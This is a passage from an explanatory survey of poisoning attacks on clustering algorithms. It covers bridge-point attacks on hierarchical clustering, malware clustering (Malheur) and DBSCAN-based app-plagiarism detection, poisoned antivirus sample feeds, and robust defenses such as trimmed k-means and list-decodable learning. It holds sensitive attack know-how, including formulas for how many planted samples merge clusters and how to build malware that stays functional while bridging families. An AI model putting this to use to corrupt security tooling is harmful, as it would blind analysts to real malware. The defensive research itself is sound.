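|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.15 / 1.29 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Random (Best) | 1.40 / 1.54 | 1.00 / 1.34 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Bridge (Best) | 2.40 / 1.40 | 1.49 / 1.31 | 33.9 / 1.02 |
| Bridge (Hard) | 3.75 / 1.21 | 2.41 / 1.10 | 34.0 / 1.02 |
| Bridge (Soft) | 3.85 / 1.22 | 2.76 / 1.12 | 33.9 / 1.02 |

The toy data consisted of 80 two-dimensional points in banana-shaped clusters. Biggio and colleagues started from four clusters and added up to 20 points. The algorithm then produced about 7 to 14 clusters, depending on the attack method. The bridge methods did the most damage, but even random points had a noticeable effect.

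For the malware test, they used a simplified version of an existing system that groups malware by its web traffic, so that analysts can write signatures for infected machines' traffic. Each run used 475 samples, drawn from 1,000 that researchers had collected in March 2010. Six features described each sample, including the number of requests it sent and the average lengths of the web addresses and responses. With up to 25 planted samples, Bridge (Soft) and Bridge (Hard) left about 20 to 25 clusters. The paper gives the initial number as about nine in one place and three in another. Nine fits the results better, because if no original cluster is spread over more than about 2.8 final ones, three original clusters would account for at most about eight of the final ones, and the rest would have to consist entirely of planted samples.

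Bridge (Soft) gradually outperformed the other methods on the malware data as the number of planted samples grew. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to links that were too long for one point to bridge. Bridge (Best) ignored such links, and Bridge (Hard) chose them only sometimes.

The digits were handwritten 0s, 1s and 6s. Each was an image of 28 by 28 pixels, with the brightness of each of the 784 pixels as a feature. Each run used 990 images, 330 of each digit. The three digits formed three clean clusters, partly because Biggio and colleagues had selected images close to the average for each digit. Planted images making up 0.2 per cent of the collection, about two images, were enough to raise the number of clusters to 100, the most the experiment allowed.

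The paper reports that at 1 per cent, each original cluster had split into about 34 fragments. That figure depends on the limit of 100 clusters, which allows about 33 for each of the three digits. A higher limit might have produced more fragments.

The fragments were also almost pure, with a Merge of 1.02. Malware analysts often prioritize purity, and by that measure the poisoned digits would look nearly as good as the clean ones. But an analyst would have to examine 100 groups instead of three.

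### Why random points fail

On the malware and digit data, the algorithm put each random point in a separate new cluster, and the grouping of the genuine data did not change. Distance explains most of this. Suppose every feature ranges from 0 to 1 and an attacker picks a random value for each of n features. The typical distance (root mean square) from the resulting point to any given genuine point is at least √(n/12). This minimum is 0.4 for two features, 0.7 for six and 5.8 for 400, about half the number of pixels in a digit image. A random image therefore lies too far from every digit to join two clusters.

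A crafted image can be much closer. The first images that the bridge methods planted looked like the digits they were meant to connect, such as a 0 and a 6.

Biggio and colleagues concluded that adding features protects clustering against random points but makes it far more vulnerable to well-designed ones. The example with points at 6, 9 and 12 suggests why. With many features, even images of the same digit tend to be far apart, and the gap between two digits may be only slightly wider than the gaps within each. A bridge point halfway across divides the wide gap into two steps shorter than many gaps inside the clusters. Any cut small enough to separate the digits again would also break up the clusters.

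Operators can use statistical methods to check whether a clustering is stable when the data contain random noise, but these checks can miss poisoning. The digit clustering would have passed such a test with random images, although two crafted images were enough to ruin it.

### Moving 3s into the cluster of 6s

Biggio and colleagues also tested an obfuscation attack on the digits. They added 100 images of the digit 3, which formed a fourth cluster on clean data. The simulated attacker wanted the 3s to join the 6s while the other clusters stayed as they were.

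For each 3, at position a, the attack finds the nearest 6, at position b, and moves the 3 towards it in a straight line:

a′ = a + α(b − a), where α = min(1, D/‖b − a‖)

D is the greatest distance the attacker may move an image. The result is a blend of the two images, or an exact copy of the 6 if D is large enough. For scale, changing 16 of the 784 pixels from black to white moves an image by a distance of 4. The algorithm could again choose its cut, this time picking the one that came closest to keeping all four digits separate.

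When D was small, the algorithm split the 3s into two or three clusters, keeping at least some of them separate from the 6s. When D was between about 3 and 4, the attack succeeded almost perfectly. The algorithm found three clusters, one of which combined the 3s and 6s, and an altered image still looked much like a 3.

Moving the images farther made the attack less successful. At distances above 4, the number of clusters rose to four again and some of the 3s separated from the 6s. Biggio and colleagues explained that at moderate distances, some altered images lay between the two digits and connected the remaining 3s to the 6s, but that these images no longer formed a bridge once they moved closer to the 6s. A smarter attacker might therefore alter only the few images needed to form a bridge. Biggio and colleagues did not test this, but the method is the same as planting a record at 8.75 to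 hide the records at 9.5, 10 and 10.5.

### Complete linkage needs a different attack

A bridge point at 4 does not bring {0, 1, 2} and {6, 7, 8} closer together under complete linkage, because their farthest members are still 8 apart. *Poisoning complete-linkage hierarchical clustering* (Biggio and Roli, 2014) presents an attack designed specifically for this algorithm and reports that it was effective on artificial data, malware and handwritten digits.

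When the distance between groups is measured between their farthest members, an attacker can exploit this by stretching a group. For example, the groups might be {0, 1, 2}, {6, 7, 8} and {13, 14, 15}, with a cut of 12. On clean data, the middle group is at distance 8 from the left group and 9 from the right group, so it joins the left one. The combined group is then at distance 15 from {13, 14, 15}, which exceeds the cut, so merging stops.

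If an attacker plants a point at 9.5, it joins the middle group, which then stretches from 6 to 9.5. The distance to the left-hand group grows from 8 to 9.5, while the distance to the right-hand group is still 9, measured from 6 to 15. The middle group's three genuine points therefore merge with the right-hand group instead of the left-hand one. Unlike a bridge point, which joins groups by shortening the distance between them, this point lengthens a distance so that the algorithm merges a different pair.

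### Limits of the experiments

The 2013 results apply to an attacker who knows the exact data, features, algorithm and settings. Biggio and colleagues presented them as a worst case against which later researchers could compare attackers who know less. They also suggested searching for attacks by treating the algorithm as a black box, an approach that other researchers later developed.

The datasets were also small, with at most about 1,100 points, partly because hierarchical clustering is slow.

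Biggio and colleagues warned against applying their results directly to other algorithms. They blamed the weakness of single linkage partly on its reliance on the closest points between clusters, and thought that methods based on averages, such as k-means, or on density might resist poisoning better, though not necessarily obfuscation. They also noted that the result of k-means depends so much on its starting centres that an attacker could hardly predict the effect of a planted point.

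The six points give some support to this view. With k = 2, k-means keeps {0, 1, 2} and {6, 7, 8} apart even after an attacker plants a point at 4. But distant points can still merge the two groups, as those at 100, 101 and 102 did in the earlier silhouette example, and a single point at 100 is enough. The sum of squared distances is 58 when 100 has its own group and the other six points share one, compared with about 6,491 when 100 shares a group with 6, 7 and 8. Requiring planted points to stay within the range of the genuine data would prevent this attack, but an operator would have to enforce that rule.

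Biggio and colleagues suggested that researchers might design a more secure clustering algorithm by treating clustering as a game between the algorithm and the attacker, as others had already done for classifiers. They did not propose such an algorithm themselves.

The search produces only a list of feature values, and the attacker must still make a real item that has them. This was easy in these experiments, because an attacker can set a pixel value directly and a malware writer can decide how many web requests a program sends. More complicated features are harder to control, and Biggio and colleagues expected attackers to need a separate solution for each application. Some of the same researchers later tested bridge attacks on Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by its behaviour.

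## 2010 to 2015: malware and app collections that anyone can add to

A bridge attack works only if the planted files reach the collection being clustered. By 2010 an attacker could get files into a security company's collection without breaking in, because companies took in files from shared sources every day. Reuters reported in 2015 that companies had responded to the growth of malware by licensing one another's scanning engines, swapping samples and sending suspicious files to services such as VirusTotal.

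Figures from late 2021 suggest what companies gain from sharing. Van Liebergen and colleagues compared VirusTotal's feed with data from tens of millions of Windows computers that ran one large company's antivirus software. Over a month, the computers encountered 17 times as many files as the feed contained, but the feed contained nearly eight times as much malware. Files typically reached the feed about four hours after they appeared on customers' machines, and subscribers could download any number of files from the past week.

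Malware authors use VirusTotal too. They upload programs during development to check whether any scanner detects them, and revise the programs until none does.

### Copied verdicts and doctored files

VirusTotal shows each scanner's verdict on a file, so antivirus companies could copy the verdicts as well as the files. Product tests encouraged this, according to *On the way to better testing*, an article on Kaspersky Lab's research site, Securelist. Testers with hundreds of thousands of files could not check them all, so they relied partly on what other scanners had found. A scanner could therefore lose marks for correctly ignoring a harmless file that its rivals had flagged.

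A German computer magazine tested how far one antivirus company's detections spread to others. It created one harmless file, asked Kaspersky Lab to add a false detection for it, and uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it. Kaspersky Lab then repeated the test publicly with 20 harmless files and added false detections for ten of them. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged those ten.

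The rival company ESET objected on its blog. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) pointed out that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files, and that one had only marked them as suspicious. Kaspersky Lab also thought that some of the alarms came from scanners' own overcautious rules. Results for the other ten files would have shown how many alarms occur when there is no verdict to copy, but Kaspersky Lab's article doesn't give them. The two companies nevertheless soon published a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, in which they accepted that mistaken verdicts can spread from one company to the next.

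A second Russian company, Dr.Web, ran a similar test but did not falsely flag any files itself. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that it sent slightly modified harmless files to a testing laboratory and described them as harmless. Seven products flagged them immediately, and half of the products did a week later.

An attacker later used the shared feed to cause real damage by inserting malicious code into a legitimate program and uploading the result. Companies correctly judged the altered file to be malicious and stored it. Their software also flagged files that closely resembled stored malware, so it began to block the legitimate program.

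In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Eugene Kaspersky (2015) described how this happened to the company he co-founded. Over several months, the company received several dozen altered files based on the Steam gaming client, a game centre from Mail.ru and the QQ messaging program. False alarms began in November 2012, when the programs' real owners released updates that resembled the altered versions. He believed that the attackers knew where each antivirus company's software looked for malicious code and had inserted the code there.

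Other companies gave Reuters similar accounts. In March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined legitimate printer software because somebody had uploaded a doctored copy. Microsoft's researchers later found hundreds, then thousands, of altered files. AVG received about four waves of bad samples a year for roughly four years, and Avast found a wide range of doctored network drivers.

In August 2015, *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals – Ex-employees* (Menn, 2015) reported that two anonymous former employees had accused Kaspersky Lab of carrying out such attacks itself. They said the company had done so on and off for more than ten years, partly to punish rivals that copied its work, and that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks. Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign and said it had been a victim in 2012. Two weeks later, when Reuters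 asked about emails from anonymous sources, the company replied that the emails might not be legitimate and repeated its denial. Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident. Sharov, whose company competed with Kaspersky Lab, said it was not clear to him that Kaspersky Lab would have attacked others deliberately.

It is still unclear who did it, but Microsoft, AVG, Avast and Kaspersky Lab all say that doctored files reached their systems. The attacks show that outsiders could poison the shared feed, but they are not examples of an attack on clustering, because they changed verdicts, which are labels.

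The ransomware variants that McAfee noticed on a virus-sharing platform are another case of poisoned labels. Christiaan Beek of McAfee reported that several companies assigned them to the family. VirusTotal's verdicts have also spread beyond the antivirus industry. Since October 2025, they have appeared on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, where users can check them before downloading a file (VirusTotal, 2025).

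### Turning a bridge point into a working program

To attack clustering through such a feed, an attacker has to upload a real file whose features put it where they want it. *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014) adapted the 2013 bridge search to Malheur, which groups malware by what it does when it runs.

Malheur works from logs of programs run in a sandbox, an isolated system that records their actions. The logs list system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file. Malheur can use sequences of calls as features, but in these experiments each feature was 1 if the program had made a particular kind of call at least once, and 0 otherwise. The older malware collection had 85 such features and the newer one had 78.

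Malheur then scales each program's list so that its length, the square root of the sum of its squares, is 1. A program with n different actions has the value 1/√n for each of them. This allows a fair comparison between programs that do a lot and programs that do little. If one program has a actions, another has b, and they share c, then

distance = √(2 − 2c/√(ab))

Programs with identical lists of actions are at distance 0, and programs with no actions in common are at distance 1.41. Two programs with 20 actions each, 16 of them shared, are 0.63 apart.

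Biggio and colleagues built a bridge between two such programs by copying one and adding actions from the other until the copy was about equally far from both. They did not use the average of the two lists because no real program could have it. Where one program opens a network connection and the other does not, the average is half a connection. In the example, the copy needs all four of the actions it lacks. It then has 24 actions and lies 0.42 from each original, so single linkage with a cut of 0.49 joins all three programs.

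The attack only adds actions, because removing one might break the program. The planted program also has to remain malicious, even though it does not have to infect anyone, because a collector may run an antivirus check first and throw out anything that looks harmless.

Bridges span shorter distances when an attacker can add actions to a program but not remove them. With a cut of 0.49, an exact midpoint can join two points up to 0.98 apart, but a copy with added actions can join two programs with equal numbers of actions only if they are no more than about 0.76 apart.

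Biggio and colleagues made these changes to the feature lists of real malware. They cited earlier research in which attackers had produced chosen sequences of system calls, and argued that a malware author could do this easily because they control everything the program does.

### Forty malware clusters become one

The older collection held 3,131 malware samples from the three years up to August 2009. Biggio and colleagues split it at random into two halves, used one half to find the best cut, and attacked the clustering of the other. They did this five times and averaged the results. The average cut was 0.49.

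The clean data formed 40 clusters. The most effective attacks reduced these to five when planted samples made up 2 per cent of the data (about 32 programs), and to one at 5 per cent (about 80 programs). The quicker search methods, which do not re-run the clustering for every candidate, needed slightly more samples to do the same damage. Randomly altered malware had no effect, as in the 2013 malware test.

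In the 2013 experiments, bridge points had mostly broken the clusters into smaller ones, because the algorithm chose a new cut after each planted point. Here the cut came from separate, clean data, which probably explains why the clusters merged instead. A fixed cut is closer to what an operator would use.

Biggio and colleagues also tried choosing bridge points by their effect on the F-measure, a score that compares the clusters with the true malware families. This worked no better than choosing them by the number of pairs they changed, so an attacker does not need to know which families the samples belong to.

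The attacks had less effect on the second collection, which consisted of 657 samples from 2013. The bridge attacks merged some clusters and then stalled, because the remaining gaps were too wide and new bridge samples formed their own clusters. Biggio and colleagues suggested that the smaller number of features gave the attacker fewer ways to alter a program. But the difference was small, 78 features compared with 85, and the collections differed in other ways. The newer one covered only five labels, two of which were generic and did not identify a particular family.

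The attack still changed about 58 per cent of the pairs of samples in the test half before it stalled. The final damage, d, was 250, which corresponds to d²/2 = 31,250 changed pairs (the paper again treats d itself as the number of pairs). The 329 samples in the test half form 53,956 pairs.

Both results assume an attacker with perfect knowledge. An attacker who did not know the cut could guess a low value and place the bridge samples closer together, but would then have to plant more of them.

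Biggio and colleagues also turned off a Malheur option that saves time by picking a small set of representative programs, called prototypes, and clustering only those. The option is most useful for large collections. With it on, a bridge program might be left out of the clustering because a nearby prototype would represent it. Biggio and colleagues compared this step to complete linkage and said that an attack on it would need substantial changes. They expected a skilled attacker to manage this, but their experiments do not show it.

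### Accusing app developers of copying

Density-based clustering looked like a possible defence because it requires more than a short distance between two points to join them. A thin line of bridge points might have too few neighbours to count as a dense region. Crussell and Kegelmeyer (2015), in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*, tested how much protection this gives.

The points 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8 from the earlier example are all core points when the radius is 2 and the minimum is three neighbours, this time counting the point itself. The point at 0, for example, has 0, 1 and 2 within its radius. The points at 2 and 6 are too far apart to connect, so DBSCAN finds two groups. A point planted at 4 has 2, 4 and 6 within its radius, so it is also a core point and merges the two groups into one.

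Changing the settings does not help much. With a minimum of four, the planted point could no longer merge the two groups, but DBSCAN would treat all six genuine points as noise even on clean data, because each has at most three points within its radius, including itself. With a radius of 1.5 and a minimum of three, DBSCAN still finds both groups on clean data and a single point at 4 has no effect, but two points at 3.33 and 4.67 merge the groups.

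Crussell and Kegelmeyer targeted AnDarwin, a tool Crussell had helped develop for finding copied Android apps. People copy apps to collect the advertising revenue. AnDarwin, which had examined 265,000 apps from 17 online markets, uses DBSCAN to group apps with very similar code. If a group contains apps from more than one developer, at least one developer has probably copied from another.

Suppose one group holds five versions of a game by one developer, and another holds three versions of a calculator by someone else. If an attacker joins the groups, AnDarwin reports eight suspicious apps where there were none. Crussell and Kegelmeyer called this a "confidence attack". The attacker aims to produce so many false alarms that analysts waste time on them or give up on the tool.

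The planted apps are easier to build than bridge samples for Malheur. AnDarwin examines an app's code without running it, so an attacker can add code that the app never uses. Crussell and Kegelmeyer noted that security analysts often work with "found data" of uncertain origin and have little idea what the clusters should look like without the attacker's contribution.

### The cost of a bridge between apps

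AnDarwin represents each app as a set of code features and measures the similarity of two apps by the number of features they share, divided by the number that at least one of them has. DBSCAN uses a minimum similarity, T, instead of a radius.

Suppose two apps have the same number of features, f, and none in common. An attacker builds a chain of apps between them, and at each step replaces a fraction x of the features with features from the far end. Neighbours in the chain share (1 − x)f features and have (1 + x)f between them, so their similarity is (1 − x)/(1 + x). Setting this equal to T gives the longest step that still connects, x = (1 − T)/(1 + T). The chain needs 1/x steps, and the number of planted apps is one fewer:

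planted apps = (1 + T)/(1 − T) − 1

With T = 0.5, each step replaces a third of the features, and two planted apps are enough. Two is the most needed for apps of equal size, since apps that already share some features are closer together.

The formula holds when DBSCAN's minimum, M, is 2 or 3, counting the point itself. If M is higher, the attacker has to place the apps closer together so that each one has enough neighbours. Crussell and Kegelmeyer showed that for odd values of M the same formula works if T is replaced by

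T′ = T^(2/(M − 1))

The table gives the resulting number of planted apps, rounded up.

| Minimum similarity T | M = 3 | M = 5 | M = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 17 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 37 | 75 |

The attacker may need up to 2M more apps if the two apps at the ends are not core points. If one app is larger than the other, the attacker also has to add gradually larger versions of the smaller one. Each can be 1/T times the size of the last, so with T = 0.8, a tenfold difference in size takes about 11 more apps.

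DBSCAN's density requirement therefore makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. The effort required rises roughly in proportion to M and does not depend on how many apps the two groups contain.

Crussell and Kegelmeyer tested the attack on 273 randomly chosen clusters, which held 1,394 apps, and tried nine ways of choosing which to merge first. A few merges sharply reduced the accuracy of plagiarism detection. Accuracy fell faster when the attacker first merged the clusters with the most original apps than when the order was random. The adjusted Rand index also changed much more than adjusted mutual information or homogeneity, so an evaluator who looked only at the last two could underestimate the damage.

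The tests planted up to about 1,200 apps, nearly as many as the genuine ones. That is a very large share of a small collection, but it would be less than half a per cent of AnDarwin's full collection. The number of planted apps needed for each merge depends on the gap between the two clusters, so the same 1,200 apps could still merge those 273 clusters even if the collection contained thousands of others.

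None of the bridges joined a third cluster by accident. Crussell and Kegelmeyer attributed this to the large number of possible code features, which leaves most of the space between clusters empty. An attacker can therefore choose exactly which clusters to merge.

### Finding the planted apps

An operator could raise T or M to make bridges harder to build, but AnDarwin would then miss some copied apps. Crussell and Kegelmeyer instead tried to remove the planted apps. They divided the data into two parts and built bridges in both. They trained a classifier on one part to recognise planted apps from measures of how unusual each app was, then used it to clean the other part.

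This worked well when the attacker had merged clusters in random order. Training on only five merges almost completely restored the accuracy of plagiarism detection, even when the attacker had made many more. Assuming too few merges worked better for the defender than assuming too many. When the attacker started with the clusters that had the most original apps, the results were less stable at high numbers of merges.

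In these tests the classifier learned from the same merge order that the attacker used. Crussell and Kegelmeyer acknowledged that a defender probably wouldn't know the attacker's strategy in advance, and proposed testing the classifier against a different one. An attacker who knew about the classifier might also plant extra apps around each bridge to make it look less isolated. This would make the attack more work but the planted apps harder to find.

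## What robust clustering can guarantee against planted points

Crussell and Kegelmeyer's classifier learned to find planted apps from attacks like those it then faced. Robust statistical methods can protect against attacks the defender knows nothing about. They limit how much a minority of bad points can change the result, wherever an attacker places them. Rubinstein and colleagues had already used one such method in ANTIDOTE, their network detector.

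Unlike stability checks based on random noise, these limits apply to deliberate attacks, but only under conditions that malware collections often fail to meet.

### One distant point

With k = 2, ordinary k-means splits the points 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8 into the two obvious groups, with a total squared distance to the centres of 4. An attacker can merge these groups by planting a point at 16. Keeping them apart would put 16 with 6, 7 and 8, which would move that group's centre to 9.25 and raise the total to 64.75. Putting all six real points in one group and leaving 16 by itself gives a total of only 58, so k-means does that. Any planted point beyond about 15.5 has the same effect.

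Squaring the distances gives distant points a lot of influence, so an obvious remedy is to add up plain distances instead. K-medoids does this, using a member of each group as its centre. With a planted point at 16, it keeps the real groups apart because that gives a total distance of 13, compared with 18 for merging them. Once the planted point passes 21, merging gives the smaller total and k-medoids fails too.

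García-Escudero and Gordaliza (1999), in *Robustness properties of k means and trimmed k means*, showed that limiting how strongly each point pulls on a centre makes a single average robust, but does not make k-means robust. If a point is far enough away, k-means gives it its own centre, which leaves too few of the k centres for the real groups.

Raising k to 3 would give the point at 16 its own group and keep the real groups separate. But an attacker could then plant another point at 30, and the real groups would merge again.

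### Discarding a share of the points

Cuesta-Albertos, Gordaliza and Matrán (1997), in *Trimmed k-means*, proposed leaving some points out of the clustering altogether. The user decides what share to discard, and the data determine which points those are. García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues, in *Robustness and Outliers*, describe the usual algorithm:

1. Choose k starting centres at random.
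2. Find each point's distance to its nearest centre, and set aside the required share of points with the largest distances.
3. Assign the remaining points to their nearest centres, and move each centre to the mean of its points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centres stop moving. Then try other starting centres and keep the cheapest result.

A point set aside in one round can return in the next. The table shows the result with the lowest objective value for the six real points under different attacks, always with k = 2.

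| Planted points | Number discarded | Groups | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | All six real points; {16} | 58 |
| 16 | 1 | {0, 1, 2}; {6, 7, 8} | 4 |
| 16, 17 | 1 | Five real points; {16, 17} | 39.3 |
| 16, 17 | 2 | {0, 1, 2}; {6, 7, 8} | 4 |
| 16, 16.1, 16.2 | 3 | One real group; the planted group | 2.02 |

Letting the algorithm discard one point completely undoes the first attack, but this defence fails if the attacker plants a second point at 17. The clustering with the lowest objective value then keeps both planted points and discards a real one, either 0 or 8.

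Trimming can also remove bridge points, which ordinary outlier checks tend to miss because no single feature is extreme. García-Escudero and colleagues give an example in which discarding 10 per cent of the data recovers three groups despite bridge points between them.

The algorithm does not always find the clustering with the lowest objective value. With one planted point at 16 and one discard, it stops at an objective value of 38.8 whenever a starting centre falls on 16. If the starting centres are two randomly chosen data points, this happens for 6 of the 21 possible pairs, so users need to try several starts.

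Trimmed k-means also favours round groups of similar size. A later method, TCLUST, allows groups of different shapes and sizes but limits the ratio between the largest and smallest spread.

### The smallest group sets the limit

The breakdown point is the smallest share of poisoned data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from its clean value. For the mean of n points it is 1/(n + 1), because one added point is enough. The median withstands any share below half. *Robust Bregman Clustering* (2018), which extends trimming to other measures of distance, also gives 1/(n + 1) for clustering without trimming.

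Trimming raises the breakdown point by an amount that depends on the data. If k − 1 groups fit the real points almost as well as k groups, a few planted points can capture the spare centre. García-Escudero and Gordaliza therefore suggested judging methods on data with clear groups. Gallegos and Ritter (2005), in *A robust method for cluster analysis*, turned this into a formal separation condition. For large datasets that meet such conditions, several trimming methods have a breakdown point equal to the share of points they discard. If they discard 5 per cent, they can withstand almost 5 per cent of planted points, wherever those points are.

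The strongest argument for robust clustering is a proof that holds against attackers who know everything about the data and the algorithm, provided the real groups are far enough apart and the operator knows how many there are.

However, the guarantee cannot exceed the size of the smallest real group. In the last row of the table, three planted points at 16, 16.1 and 16.2 form a tighter group than either real one. Discarding them would leave the two real groups, with a k-means objective of 4. Discarding a whole real group lowers the objective to 2.02, so trimmed k-means discards three real points and keeps the planted ones. García-Escudero and colleagues conclude that no clustering method can be expected to withstand more added points than its smallest group contains. If the attacker can replace real points instead of adding new ones, the limit may be half that.

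This rules out a useful guarantee for many malware collections because they contain so many tiny groups. An operator who wants to keep every group of ten files can expect protection only if the attacker plants fewer than ten files, however large the collection is.

### Which clusters survive

A large cluster can survive an attack that destroys a small one, but a breakdown point describes the whole clustering. *Dissolution point and isolation robustness* (Hennig, 2008) therefore proposed a measure for each cluster. Each original cluster is compared with every cluster found after the attack, ignoring the planted points. The score for a pair is the number of points they have in common divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. If no new cluster scores more than 0.5, the original has dissolved. The dissolution point is the smallest proportion of added points that can cause this.

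When the planted point at 16 merges the two groups of three, each original group shares three points with the new group of six, so both score exactly 0.5 and have dissolved. The threshold is fairly lenient. In the attack with 16 and 17, trimmed k-means may discard 0 and put 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8 together. The original group {6, 7, 8} then scores 3/5 and counts as having survived, although it has absorbed two points from the other group.

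Trimmed k-means does well by this measure when the groups are clear, while k-means and k-medoids with a fixed k do badly. For single and complete linkage, the result depends on how the operator stops the merging. If single linkage stops when two groups remain, a planted point beyond 12 makes the real groups merge first, because it is more than 4 away from its nearest neighbour. If merging stops at a fixed distance, say 2.5, a point at 16 harmlessly forms its own group, but a bridge point at 4 still merges the two real groups.

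Under Hennig's second measure, a method is isolation robust if a limited number of added points cannot join clusters that are far enough apart. Single linkage with a fixed cut t is isolation robust because m added points can bridge a gap of at most (m + 1)t. An attacker can still bridge short gaps, as the tests on Malheur showed.

No method with a fixed k is isolation robust, because the operator may have chosen the wrong k. Suppose the real groups are {0, 1, 2}, {10, 11, 12} and {20.5, 21.5, 22.5}, and an operator runs trimmed k-means with k = 2 and one point discarded. The middle group joins the left-hand group, because the total squared distance to the cluster centres is then 112.8, compared with 124.5 if it joins the right-hand group. If an attacker plants a copy of the real point at 1, the total for joining the left-hand group rises to 124.8, and the middle group joins the right-hand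 group instead. Trimming doesn't help, because the planted point is identical to a real one.

Letting the software choose the number of groups can help, depending on how it chooses. Hennig found that some methods based on statistical models cope well with extreme outliers if they use the Bayesian information criterion to choose the number. Attackers then have to use bridge points instead. Choosing the number by average silhouette is not isolation robust.

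### A guarantee for ordinary k-means

Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues looked for conditions under which ordinary k-means is safe without trimming. Their *Clustering Oligarchies* (2013) assumes that no two points, real or planted, are more than 1 apart. Without this limit, very distant points would make every standard method they studied merge real groups.

Their bound depends on how clear and how balanced the real groups are. Suppose every distance between groups is more than α times every distance within a group, no group contains more than a share β of the real points, and the widest group has diameter s. With N real points and m planted ones, the share of pairs of real points that change under k-means is at most

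(8/α²)·(1 + 4m/(N·s²)) + 2kβ²

For example, suppose 10,000 real points fall into 20 equal groups, with α = 10 and s = 0.05. With ten planted points the bound is 0.31, so at most 31 per cent of pairs can change. Merging all 20 groups would change 95 per cent of pairs, so the bound rules out such a merger. With 100 planted points, 1 per cent of the collection, the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee.

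The last term is a problem even without an attack. Since β is at least 1/k, the term is at least 2/k. For two groups it is 1 or more, so the bound gives no protection. For 20 equal groups it is 0.1, but two unrelated ways of dividing the points into 20 equal groups differ on only about 9.5 per cent of pairs. The bound can therefore exclude a large merger, but it cannot show that the original groups survived.

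Ackerman and colleagues proved a similar result for the standard k-means algorithm with random starting points, provided it is run enough times. With equal groups and few planted points, their formula requires roughly e^k·ln(2/ε) runs, where k is the number of groups and ε is the acceptable chance of failure. For ε = 0.05, that is about 28 runs for two groups but 1.8 billion for 20. Fewer runs may work in practice, but the proof does not cover them.

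Methods that always find very clearly separated groups, such as single, complete and average linkage, are more vulnerable if the user fixes the number of groups, k. Ackerman and colleagues showed that k − 1 planted points can be enough to merge all the real groups, however large and well separated they are. K-means has the same weakness when its starting points are chosen to be far apart.

### Convex clustering

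Convex clustering avoids both random starts and a fixed k. It gives each data point x a movable stand-in y, then chooses the stand-ins that minimise

½·Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ)² + γ·Σ wᵢⱼ·|yᵢ − yⱼ|

The first sum covers all points and keeps each stand-in near its own point. The second covers all pairs and pulls the stand-ins together, with the strength γ and the weights w set by the user. Points whose stand-ins coincide form a cluster. The problem has only one optimal solution.

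With all weights equal to 1, the six real points form the two correct groups when γ is at least 2/3 and less than 1. The lower limit is the greatest distance within a group divided by the group's size. The upper limit is the distance between the groups' means divided by the total number of points.

Zheng and Li (2025), in *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study*, used limits of this kind to work out when altered data must give the same groups. In their example, the points 0, 2, 10 and 14 form two pairs. They calculated that the point at 10 could move anywhere between 8.8 and about 22.7 without changing the result, but this range assumes that γ suits the altered data. If an operator has already set γ to 2, which works on the clean data, the second pair splits once the moving point passes 18.

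They also tested the method on one feature of 100 records from the Iris dataset, a standard collection of flower measurements. They shifted the values for five flowers by the same amount. Shifts between −1.15 and 4.30 left the groups unchanged, but at 4.30 six flowers changed group. In a search of shifts up to 7 in either direction, the most damaging was −6.45, with a damage score of 4,974, equivalent to about half of all pairs. Altering 5 per cent of the data was therefore enough to change much of the grouping, although this took a much larger shift.

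Zheng and Li moved existing points, whereas a poisoner usually adds new ones. In the six-point example with γ = 0.8, adding a point at 16 does no harm, because it pulls equally on all the stand-ins for the real points. Adding a point at 4 merges everything into one group, as it does under single linkage. With γ = 0.7, the point at 4 would only form its own group, so the operator's choice of γ decides whether the attack works.

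### When most of the data may be bad

All of these guarantees assume that planted points are a minority, usually a small one. If they may be the majority, no method can reliably give a single correct answer. Suppose the real data are 0, 1 and 2, and an attacker adds two more groups, one with 6, 7 and 8 and the other with 12, 13 and 14. All three groups have the same size and shape, so nothing in the data shows which one is real.

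In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017) studied list-decodable learning, in which a method returns a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth. In the example, the list of possible means would be 1, 7 and 13. The list has to be longer when a smaller share of the data is honest. If a tenth of the data is honest, an attacker can make nine equally convincing copies, so the list may need ten answers.

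Clustering is part of the method's defence against planted points. Points that would shift the answer a lot look different enough from the honest data for the algorithm to separate them into another group. The planted points that remain resemble the honest data, so they can shift the answer only slightly.

Somebody still has to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues showed that a small number of verified points can be enough to determine which candidate to choose. In the example, one trusted value of 1.5 would be enough to pick the mean of 1. An analyst with many malware families would need some trusted files from each of them, but there are no trusted files for new families.

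Finding several groups at once is harder than finding one honest source. *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (2024) studies data from several well-separated groups, where the planted points may outnumber the smallest group. If the smallest real group makes up 1 per cent of the data and the attacker controls 5 per cent, the attacker can create five fake groups of the same size. A list that includes every real group must then also leave room for fakes. The paper's algorithm estimates every real group's mean with close to the best possible accuracy and adds few extra entries to the list. It first separates the data into rough clusters where it can, then searches within them for groups of different sizes.

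Three papers from 2025 develop the theory further. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* names list-decodable algorithms for different statistical problems and notes that its own techniques can be combined with them. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* concerns the accuracy of the answers on the list, but even with a more accurate list, the operator must still decide which groups are real. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* concerns attackers who adapt to the data.

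### Real groups that look like contamination

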